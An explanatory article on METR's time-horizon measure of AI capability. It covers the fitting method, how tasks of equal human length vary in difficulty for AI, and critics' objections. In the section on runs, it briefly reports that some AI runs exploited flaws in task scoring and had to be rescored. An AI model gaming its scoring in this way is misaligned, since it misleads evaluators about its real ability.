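# Differences Between Tasks of Equal Length and Uncertainty in Measuring AI Capability

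## How task lengths become a time horizon

A time horizon measures an AI system's capability in human working time. It is the task length, defined as the time a skilled human needs to complete the task, at which the system's predicted success rate equals a stated level, usually 50%. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Over those years, the horizon of the leading systems doubled about every seven months. By March 2026, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

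Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. Suppose two programming tasks each take a human two hours. An AI attempts each task eight times, solving one every time and the other never. Its average success rate at two hours is 50%. A second AI that solved each task on four of eight attempts would have the same average and, if its other results matched the first AI's, the same time horizon.

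Something close to this happens in METR's own data. Its task collection includes five machine-learning research problems, each assigned a length of eight hours. In March 2026 METR listed the publicly available tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed at least once. Four of the five problems were on the list, with success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. The fifth was not, which implies that Opus 4.5 solved it every time. The next model, Opus 4.6, solved three of the four on every attempt and the remaining one on 86% of attempts. Researchers disagree about how much such differences undermine the published horizons, and much of the disagreement is about how METR gets from a list of tasks to a single number.

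### The tasks and their human times

METR calls the whole set of tasks in a measurement a task suite. The first one, TH1, had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) released TH1.1, for which it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53, some because the instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. TH1.1 has 228 tasks from three sources:

- 66 come from SWAA ("software atomic actions"), a set of single-step questions that take a human between one and 30 seconds. One asks which of four files is a shell script.
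- 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks that run from about a minute to about 30 hours. A nine-minute example is a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute example is a script that converts data from one format to another when the rules have to be inferred from samples.
- 5 come from RE-Bench, the eight-hour research problems mentioned above.

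METR has since published another round of measurements, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The horizons METR published on its public chart from January to May 2026 are based on TH1.1, as are several of the outside reanalyses.

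To find the length of an HCAST task, METR pays professionals to attempt it and times them. Kwa and colleagues report that these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, work in the same computing environment as the AI, and earn bonuses for success and speed. (METR's own staff timed the SWAA questions, using a web tool accurate enough for tasks of a second or two.) Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say that a task typically has about four human attempts. METR discards the failed attempts and combines the successful ones with a geometric mean, which for two attempts is the square root of their product. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task length is two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR uses the geometric mean because human times are skewed, with a few people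 taking much longer than the rest, and because Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts AI performance better than the ordinary average.

RE-Bench instead fixes the time at eight hours and scores how far people get. An AI has to reach the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, by Nguyen and Fithian's count, often because too few people succeeded. For these tasks, it used an expert's estimate instead. The later steps treat both measured and estimated lengths as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026) tests the effects of this simplification in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*.

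A task's length also depends on who is timed. The paid professionals are new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes two hours for someone like a new hire or a freelancer. In a small experiment with issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One of those issues took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

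### Runs, scores and families

A run is one attempt by an AI at one task. The AI works inside a scaffold, a program that gives the language model tools such as a command line and feeds the results back to it. The run ends when the AI submits an answer or uses up its budget. The original paper used about eight runs for each pair of AI and task. METR now uses six, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff then check for runs in which the AI exploited a flaw in the scoring, and rescore them where necessary.

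METR scores every run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only right and wrong answers. For tasks scored between 0 and 1, METR sets a passing threshold that represents human performance, which for HCAST is the same target the human was trying to reach. Even good partial work counts as a fail if it falls below the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is roughly one hour under this scoring and nearly two hours with partial credit. Kwa and colleagues think the partial-credit figure overstates the model's ability, because on most tasks averaging a score of one half is easier than matching human performance half the time.

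Some tasks are near-copies of one another. HCAST has a group that asks for crosswords of different sizes, and an AI that can build a three-by-three crossword will probably manage other small ones. METR puts such tasks into a task family. TH1.1 has 79 families, with between one and 20 tasks each. So that a large family does not dominate the result, each task gets a weight of one over the square root of the size of its family:

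w = 1/√n

A task that is alone in its family has a weight of 1. In a family of four, each task has a weight of 0.5, for a total of 2. In a family of 20, each task has a weight of about 0.22, for a total of about 4.5. The rule is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally, which would give the family of 20 a total weight of 20, and weighting all families equally, which would give it a total weight of 1. METR reports that dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

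### The success curve

With a length and a set of passes and fails for every task, METR fits a curve to the results of each AI. The curve gives the chance of success p on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Two numbers in the formula belong to the AI. One is h, the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, exp(0) is 1, and p is one half. The other is β, the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

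p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Only the ratio of h to t matters. With β = 1, each doubling of the task length halves the odds. With β = 0.6, each doubling cuts the odds by about a third, so the curve is flatter and the AI fails more of the short tasks and solves more of the long ones. For an AI with a 50% horizon of four hours, the two slopes give these success rates:

| Task length | β = 1 | β = 0.6 |
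|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |

(Anyone comparing slopes between papers should check the logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian count task length in doublings, and a METR slope of 1 is about 0.69 in their units.)

METR chooses h and β by maximum likelihood, which means that it looks for the pair of values under which the observed passes and fails are most probable. Write S for the share of runs that the AI passed on a task. The quantity to maximise is the sum, over all tasks, of

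w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

METR fits each AI's results separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the older models' horizons. It calculates a confidence interval by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs many times and repeating the fit each time.

The design borrows from item-response models, which psychologists use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. METR's version sets a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of its human time instead of estimating it. Two tasks with the same human time therefore have the same difficulty on the curve, regardless of how the AIs performed on them.

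The S-shaped curve also isn't based on a theory of how AIs fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, treats the curve as a convenient form. The paper also tried a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time, and got similar model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues judged that the S-shaped curve fit METR's first suite fairly well, apart from a jump in success between the SWAA questions and all tasks longer than a minute.

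### Horizons at other success rates

Once h and β are known, the horizon at any success rate follows from the odds formula. Fix p and solve for t:

(h / t)^β = p / (1 − p)

h / t = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR (2026) gives this formula in its note on modelling assumptions. The term in brackets is 1 at p = 0.5, so t equals h, and it is one quarter at p = 0.8. An AI with h = 4 hours and β = 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 4 × 1/4 = 1 hour. With β = 0.6, the exponent is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and one quarter to that power is about 0.099, so the 80% horizon falls to about 24 minutes while the 50% horizon stays at 4 hours.

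Real models have slopes in this range. Kwa and colleagues found 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which corresponds to a β from 1 down to about 0.77. The figures in METR's March 2026 note imply a ratio of about ten for Claude Opus 4.6, or a β close to 0.6.

Two numbers fix the entire curve, so the 80% horizon does not separately measure how an AI does on easier tasks. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that an AI's 80% horizon can even fall when the AI gets better at hard tasks, the ones it solves about a fifth of the time, because the improvement flattens the curve.

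The formula also gives horizons at success rates where the data cannot support an estimate. For the AI with h = 4 hours, the 98% horizon is about five minutes if β is 1 and about 22 seconds if β is 0.6. METR does not publish figures like these. According to its January note, measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, almost none of them faulty, but TH1.1 has only 228 tasks in total.

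### Three meanings of "50% at two hours"

A 50% horizon of two hours fits at least three situations. The AI might have a 50% chance of solving each two-hour task. It might always solve half of the two-hour tasks and never solve the other half. Or it might always solve some of them, never solve others, and solve the rest only some of the time.

Running each task several times shows whether a model passes it about half the time or almost always gets the same result. If the chance of passing is 50% on each run, the chance that eight runs all end the same way is 2 in 256, or less than 1%. So if most tasks in a suite have eight passes or eight failures, the model's chance of passing most of them is not 50%.

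The fitted curve cannot distinguish tasks that are each solved half the time from an even mix of tasks that are always solved and tasks that never are. Take ten two-hour tasks of equal weight. If the model passes exactly half of its runs on each task, S is 0.5 for all ten. If it always solves five tasks and never solves the others, S is 1 for five and 0 for five. Either way the values of S add up to 5, and since p is the same for all ten tasks, their contribution to the log-likelihood is w × (5 log p + 5 log(1 − p)), so the fit gives the same h and β. Nguyen and Fithian make this averaging explicit in their definition of a horizon. Their success curve at length t is an average over all the tasks of that length in some wider population, and the horizon is the length at which the average reaches the chosen rate.

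This difference matters a lot to someone using the AI. If each attempt is like a coin flip, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%, provided that the user can recognise a good result. If the AI always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, a second attempt adds nothing, and it is more useful to learn which tasks the AI can solve. According to METR, the reality is between these two cases. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

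### What a horizon is not

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take humans, not how long an AI works unattended. The calculation does not use the AI's own working time, so an AI that runs all night may still have a short horizon. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than humans, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. An AI with a two-hour horizon may therefore finish a two-hour task in minutes.

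An AI can be too unreliable to trust with tasks much shorter than its time horizon. In the table above, the AI with a four-hour horizon and the flatter slope fails about one 15-minute task in six. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors have serious consequences or are hard to spot.

A time horizon also depends on the kind of work measured. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR applied the same method to tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

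A set of independent short tasks does not count as one long task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them and finish in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier faults.

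## The view that task length predicts difficulty well enough

METR's method assigns the same difficulty to tasks of the same length, although Kwa and colleagues write that tasks with the same human time vary widely in how hard they are for AI models. They claim only that, over a range from one second to 30 hours, length separates easy tasks from hard ones well enough to show how fast AI systems are improving. The remaining errors mostly push all models' horizons in the same direction, so they matter much less for the trend than for any single horizon.

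### Success falls as tasks get longer

The main evidence that length predicts difficulty is a regression in the 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues ran 12 leading models and four slightly weaker ones, all released between 2019 and 2025, on the 170 tasks of TH1. They averaged each task's success rate over all the models, then fitted a straight line to these averages against the logarithm of human time.

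The line slopes downward, with an R² of 0.83 in the paper's chart and about 0.80 in its text. This means that log length accounted for about four fifths of the variation in average success between tasks, a correlation of about −0.9. That is strong for a predictor that comes from timing people and uses no information about how AIs perform.

*BRIDGE* (2026) found nearly the same number, an R² of 0.81, using a different method. It used an item-response model to infer each task's difficulty from AI results, then compared those difficulties with log human time on METR's tasks. The agreement shows that the relationship doesn't depend on METR's way of averaging, but it doesn't show that the relationship would hold for a new set of tasks, since the tasks were METR's own.

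R² can be high over such a wide range even when the relationship is weak in the middle. Every model in the paper from GPT-3.5 onwards solved at least 95% of the SWAA questions, which take a human 30 seconds at most. On the eight-hour RE-Bench problems, only o3 and o4-mini had success rates above 11%. A line connecting such different groups will fit fairly well even if length barely predicts difficulty for the tasks between them. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, similarly objects that the straight line looks good only for the SWAA questions and that something else is happening above one minute.

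The objection is partly right. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for a curved relationship between human time and AI difficulty, and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a human ten times as long is barely harder for an AI. Outside that range, they found a relationship close to a straight line, including for the longer tasks that matter most for current models.

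The growth in horizons doesn't depend on the SWAA questions either. When Kwa and colleagues left them out and used only models released since 2023, the doubling time was 172 days, compared with 207 days for all tasks and models since 2019. They considered the difference within the margin of error, though that margin is wide with so few models.

METR has also considered giving each task its own difficulty for AIs, separate from its human time. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR called the effect on time horizons unclear but thought it was relatively unlikely to move them outside their confidence intervals. This is a judgement, and the intervals are wide enough that the horizons could change a lot and still fall within them.

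### Messier tasks of the same length

Kwa and colleagues also looked for what makes some tasks harder than expected for their length. When they read transcripts of failed runs, they noticed that models struggled if a task gave no clear feedback or required them to look for information. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the AI had to work out a hidden function and was penalized each time it tested the function.

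To examine this more systematically, the team drew up a list of 16 "messiness" factors. They chose properties that they expected to affect AI performance and to be more common in real work than in their tasks. Two contractors and a researcher supplied the ratings for the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, marking each factor as present or absent. Examples are:

- The task limits something that the AI can't replenish, such as the number of guesses.
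- The environment changes in ways that matter even if the AI does nothing.
- A relatively weak human with the right background would have a more than 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the task.
- The task provides no way to check an answer before submitting it.

A task's messiness score is how many of 16 factors it has. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. For comparison, Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

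For each task, they then subtracted the success rate predicted from its length from the observed rate, and compared the difference with the task's messiness score. For the models of that time, each additional point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points. This estimate implies that if models solve a task with a score of 2 in 60% of attempts, they solve a task of equal length with a score of 6 in about 28%.

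Messiness explained only a quarter of the variation that length left over (the R² of this second regression was 0.25). The rest had other causes, including chance.

The team considered the change in this gap over time the more important result. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner subset. The models did worse on messy tasks throughout but improved on both kinds at about the same rate, and the team found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. If messiness only lowers the level of performance, a suite of fairly clean tasks can still give the right rate of progress.

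This argument has several limitations. The team chose the factors partly because they seemed to make tasks harder for 2025 models, and they warn that the scores may be less predictive for models released much earlier or later. Longer tasks also tended to be messier, and the suite had very few short, messy tasks, so the effects of length and messiness are hard to separate. Since no task scored above 8, the comparison provides little evidence about work as messy as a research paper.

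One small experiment also shows that it is hard to guess what will make a task difficult for an AI. The team took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file names with meaningless ones and removed the name of the report from the question. The time humans needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. When the question didn't name the report, o1 searched more broadly.

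Newer evidence casts some doubt on the claim that progress is equally fast on messy work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that horizons on real research work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. The data cover only four months at one company, so they can't settle the question, but they come from the kind of work that METR's 2025 comparison lacked.

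### Why a constant error leaves the trend unchanged

Suppose that METR's human times are all too long by the same factor k. The success curve depends only on the ratio of the horizon h to the task length t, so the fitted horizon of every model is also too long by the factor k. On a logarithmic scale, this adds the same amount to each horizon:

log(k × h) = log k + log h

METR finds the doubling time by fitting a straight line to log horizons against release dates. If every task length is wrong by the same factor, every log horizon shifts by the same amount, so the line's slope and the doubling time don't change. For example, three models released 207 days apart might have measured horizons of 30, 60 and 120 minutes. If all the task lengths are twice what they should be, the true horizons are 15, 30 and 60 minutes, which still double every 207 days.

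The same reasoning applies to differences between tasks of equal length, provided that they affect all models alike. A suite that happens to contain unusually easy two-hour tasks will raise every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated by what proportion each model did better or worse on each task than the task's length predicted. The average correlation between models was 0.38, so models tend to do better or worse than predicted on the same tasks, and that part of the error largely cancels in the trend. But 0.38 is well below 1, so a good deal of the deviation is specific to one model or due to chance.

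The trend was therefore much less uncertain than single horizons. The paper's doubling time of 207 days had a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, or about 19% in either direction. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote in a note METR published in January 2026 that the error on a single horizon is usually a factor of about two in each direction.

Forecasts also depend far more on how fast the horizon grows than on its current length. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching one month of human work, or 167 hours, would take about eight more doublings. At 218 days each, that is 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, this would add one doubling, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would add 4.8 years. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its announcement of the paper, METR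 was fairly confident only that horizons double between one and four times a year. That range is much wider than the paper's confidence interval because it allows for problems that resampling the same tasks can't detect.

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 gives a practical test of whether errors cancel. If the old and new tasks differed only in their general level of difficulty, all horizons should have moved by about the same factor. Instead, METR reported that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The change of about a fifth is modest for a forecast, but a constant error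 would have left the doubling time unchanged.

### Errors that grow with task length

Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, has raised a more specific problem. METR has human times for most of its shorter tasks, but for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more. It estimated the times for the other 26. If the estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low, the error is no longer the same at every length, and it affects the newest models most because they are the ones that can solve long tasks.

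Kwa's answer, in the January note that METR published, is that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that changes with length would not affect the doubling time much. A simple case shows what he means. Suppose that the true length of a task, in minutes, is its measured length to the power 0.9. The two agree at one minute and drift apart from there:

| Measured length | True length |
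|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 1 hour | 40 minutes |
| 8 hours | 4 hours 19 minutes |
| 30 hours | 14 hours 11 minutes |

Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplication:

log(true length) = 0.9 × log(measured length)

A horizon is a task length, so the same rule applies to it. When a model's measured horizon doubles, its true horizon grows by only 0.9 of a doubling. A measured doubling time of 131 days therefore becomes 131 / 0.9, or about 146 days. If the exponent were 1.1, meaning that METR understated the length of long tasks, the doubling time would be about 119 days. An error of nearly a factor of two in task length at eight hours changes the doubling time by about a tenth.

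This supports Kwa for errors that build up gradually over the whole range. Cunningham is concerned about errors concentrated in the long tasks, which can distort the estimated doubling time more over a short period. If every horizon is correct except the latest, which is twice as long as it should be, correcting it removes one doubling between the first model and the last. Over six years with a doubling time of 196 days, the measured horizon doubles about 11 times, and removing one doubling lengthens the doubling time to about 215 days, counting only from the first model to the last. Over one year with a doubling time of 89 days, the measured horizon doubles about four times, and the same correction lengthens the doubling time to about 118 days, a change of roughly a third.

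This problem therefore probably has little effect on the long-run trend, but it could distort the apparent acceleration since 2024. Kwa acknowledges in his note that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. True progress could also be faster than measured. Kwa and colleagues suspected that METR underestimates how long its long tasks take humans, because it counts only successful attempts, and often fewer than half of the attempts at long tasks succeed.

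The 2025 paper contains a real example of how much a length-dependent error can matter. METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems from open-source projects. Annotators had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors, who had not had that time with the code, averaged 33 minutes on four problems rated at under 15 minutes, to which METR had assigned a length of about 4 minutes. On two problems rated at one to four hours, they averaged 132 minutes, close to the assigned 120.

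The time estimates were thus too low by a factor of about eight for short tasks and about right for long ones. This lowered the measured horizons of weaker models. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, whereas o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks for models released in 2024. Kwa and colleagues name the skewed estimates as a possible cause of this difference. The contractors' times for the short and long problems imply an exponent of about 0.4 rather than 0.9, which would lengthen the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified from 70 days to more than 170. Six problems are too few for a proper correction, but an error of this kind could account for the whole difference.

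### What Kwa stands by

In the January note, which METR published nine months after the paper, Kwa writes that many people overstate the precision of time horizons. His example is Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR had reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and sees little sense in caring about 10% or 20% differences between models. Reasonable choices about how to time humans could shift the horizons by more than 25%. For instance, using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would raise the average human time by about 25%.

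He still defends the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, and the date it implies for an AI with a horizon of one working month, around 2030. He considers these the most important numbers in the paper. Horizons that range over several orders of magnitude can reveal a rate of improvement even when each one is imprecise. He argues that it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Calculated from GPT-2 and o3 alone, the doubling time would be about 165 days with the first figure and about 203 with the second. The difference is noticeable, but both are rapid exponential growth, and a line fitted to all the models depends less on GPT-2.

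This defence depends on the task suite covering the whole range of abilities being compared. Kwa writes that METR did only as much work as it needed for a sufficiently robust result, because making tasks and paying people to attempt them was very expensive. There is therefore too little data to compare some subsets of tasks. He also had "increasing worries" as models approached the top of the suite, where METR lacked tasks of two hours or more. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were saying that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

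## The view that tasks of equal length differ too much

METR's critics make two claims that are easy to confuse. Some say that the time horizon is noisy because tasks of the same length differ so much, and the suite has so few long ones, that a slightly different choice of tasks could have produced a very different number. Others say that the time horizon measures the wrong thing because how long a task takes a human doesn't correspond to how hard it is for an AI, or does so only for the kind of task METR uses.

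With thousands of software tasks of every length, METR could measure a model's time horizon quite precisely, but the extra precision would not be useful if human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. The satirical post *METR Time Horizon 2.0* illustrates this with Microsoft Excel. On a suite of 23 tasks, Excel had an 80% horizon of 6.5 hours, more than double that of the best AI model on METR's chart, and a 50% horizon of 54 working weeks. Excel's horizons are this long because people working unaided are slow at the things it does, and adding more tasks of that kind would make the absurd result more precise.

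### Few tasks and one dominant topic

In *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, shash42 notes that TH1 had only 14 tasks that take a human between one and four hours. The horizons of the leading models passed through this range during 2025, rising from about one hour to more than four. Six of the 14 tasks took more than two hours, and most of those six were capture-the-flag contests, security exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

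Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, give or take 15 percentage points, and none of the tasks of two to four hours. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, so the model solved more than half of the tasks just above that horizon. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, and to get close to zero at two to four hours it had to be too low at shorter lengths. The curve fell below the 95% confidence interval of the observed success rate both at 30 to 60 minutes and at one to two hours.

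shash42 suspects that the zero had to do with the topic. Hacking skills can be misused, and Anthropic may have been cautious about training its model on them. This is a guess, but it points to a real weakness in the method: when one topic dominates a band of lengths, the curve can't tell the effect of the topic from the effect of length.

Suppose a model solves 60% of machine-learning tasks and no security contests, whatever their length. It attempts eight machine-learning tasks of one to two hours, then five security contests and one machine-learning task of two to four hours. Its expected success rate is 60% on the shorter tasks and 10% on the longer ones. On the curve, the whole drop appears as an effect of length, although it comes entirely from the change in topic. If the next model also solves 60% of security contests, its success rate on the longer tasks rises to 60% and its horizon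 rises sharply, although it has only learned a new topic. To separate the effects of length and topic, METR would need enough short security contests and long tasks on other topics to compare them.

The post's title refers to a related problem. METR's collaborators published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, so a company that wanted a longer horizon could buy or generate training data on the same topics. shash42 doesn't accuse anyone of this, and AI companies have other reasons to train models on security and machine learning. With 14 tasks in the range, one or two extra successes noticeably raise the horizon, whether or not the company intended that.

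shash42 also asked what the horizon adds to an ordinary benchmark score. Using only each model's overall accuracy, the lengths of the tasks and the same slope for every model, shash42 got the familiar exponential trend. The algebra of the fit explains why. If the slope β is fixed, the maximum-likelihood value of h is the one for which

Σ w × (S − p) = 0

where the sum runs over all tasks. The predicted number of passes, after weighting, has to equal the actual number, and it doesn't matter which tasks the model passed. A model that solved only long tasks would get the same horizon as one that solved equally many short ones. METR fits β as well, which adds another condition:

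Σ w × (S − p) × log t = 0

Now the fit does depend on whether the passes are on short or long tasks. It still takes no account of their topics.

A METR employee, commenting on the post in a personal capacity, said that many other curves also produce exponential growth on METR's tasks, so the trend doesn't depend on the S-shape. Another reader repeated METR's regression without the very short SWAA questions and found that length still explained about half of the variation in average success. These replies support the trend but not the specific estimate of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

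Kwa largely agrees with the critics about training. In his January note for METR, he writes that AI companies can use any automatically scored task for training. He says METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies' own to avoid overestimating real-world ability, and that doing so is hard. He also sees a possible selection bias, since METR mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in a year or two.

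METR's confidence intervals account for only part of the problem. They correctly widen when a band has few tasks. But randomly redrawing tasks from a band of mostly security contests usually gives another band of mostly security contests, so the interval is little help in estimating how the results would change with other topics.

### The same length in other kinds of work

METR's own research provides some of the best evidence that an hour of human work means different things in different fields. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some information about how long the tasks take humans. The benchmarks covered science questions, mathematics contests, programming, computer use, video and self-driving cars.

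The team ran almost no new experiments. For most benchmarks, it fitted the same kind of success curve as before, with a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Where it had only a model's overall score, it used the average slope from METR's original suite, at which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and then found the horizon that would produce the observed score. METR warns that using this slope can cause large errors when a horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length. The team used a different method for self-driving.

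Science questions, mathematics contests and programming all gave 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, two benchmarks in which the AI operates desktop programs or websites, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. If a model has a 100-minute horizon for software and one 50 times shorter for computer use, a two-minute computer-use task is as hard for it as a 100-minute software task. In a suite that mixed such tasks, their lengths would wrongly suggest that they differ greatly in difficulty for that model.

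The exact factor is uncertain. METR estimated the human times for OSWorld by dividing the lengths of recorded demonstrations by 0.72, because humans succeeded on only 72% of the tasks. OSWorld's creators also traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better tools might remove much of the gap there, though METR doubts that this explains the poor results on WebArena. Still, human times that were off by a factor of two or three wouldn't account for a 40-fold gap.

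METR replies that time horizons differ between fields but grow in a similar pattern. Horizons for computer use doubled about as fast as those for software and were some two years behind. The researchers found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But the doubling time was about three months for a set of mathematics contest problems and about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. So forecasters can't simply apply METR's doubling time for one field to another.

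For video, the horizon was not a useful measure of a model's abilities. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

Long videos may contain a lot of irrelevant footage. METR tested this with CG-Bench, whose creators marked the segments needed to answer each question. It ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on the benchmark's 3,000 questions. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling in the length of the relevant segments, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3, so there may be no relationship. METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning. Video length also differs from human working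 time, because a person can skip through a recording, so the result doesn't directly refute METR's method. But it shows that a horizon can be very misleading when the chosen length has little to do with difficulty.

A result from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, is harder to dismiss because the work resembles METR's own tasks. OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model could do it, and METR reports that o1's success had no significant correlation with price range. Price is an imperfect measure of time, since a client may pay more for reasons other than the hours involved. But Kwa writes in his January note that price should be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours, and that he still doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

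Even a strong correlation doesn't show that length itself makes tasks hard. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, models' success rates fell steeply as the time humans needed increased. METR suspects that the harder problems are difficult for other reasons and also happen to take longer. If so, length can predict success well on these problems but fail on tasks that are long but otherwise easy. The relationship between length and success can also change as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it appeared strong for the older GPT-4 Turbo and weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

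### Unrealistic tasks and too few testers

The writer Nathan Witkin is probably the chart's harshest critic. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), he argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace human knowledge workers.

Witkin bases his case partly on the original paper, in which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks lack much of the messiness of real work and that the AI never has to deal with other agents. He points out that no model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He thinks this should have been the headline result, since these tasks look most like real jobs.

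METR answers that models improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on clean ones. The 30% is also hard to interpret by itself, because the messier tasks tended to be longer, and models would have done worse on them anyway.

Witkin also found that many solutions were available online. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. TH1 used only part of HCAST, so he tried to match its 46 HCAST task families with the risk ratings in the HCAST paper. Of the 35 families he could confirm, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks without public solutions.

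A leaked solution makes a task easier than its length suggests, but only for models that have memorised it, which excludes any trained before it appeared. Because this error differs between models, it may not cancel out of the trend, unlike a constant error in the human times. Witkin's count gives the number of tasks at risk, but not the number of successes that came from memory.

Witkin considers the human times a more serious problem. The HCAST team recruited 140 people, mainly through the professional contacts of METR's staff, and collected 563 attempts. The 2025 paper used only 286 successful attempts, or about three per task by Witkin's estimate. He argues that so few people from one network can't represent software engineers in general.

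Having few testers mostly makes the times noisy, but recruiting them from one network could bias the times in one direction. METR responds that it never set out to time the average engineer. In the January note, Kwa describes the testers as skilled professionals and says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Testers who were faster by the same factor on every task would shorten every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged.

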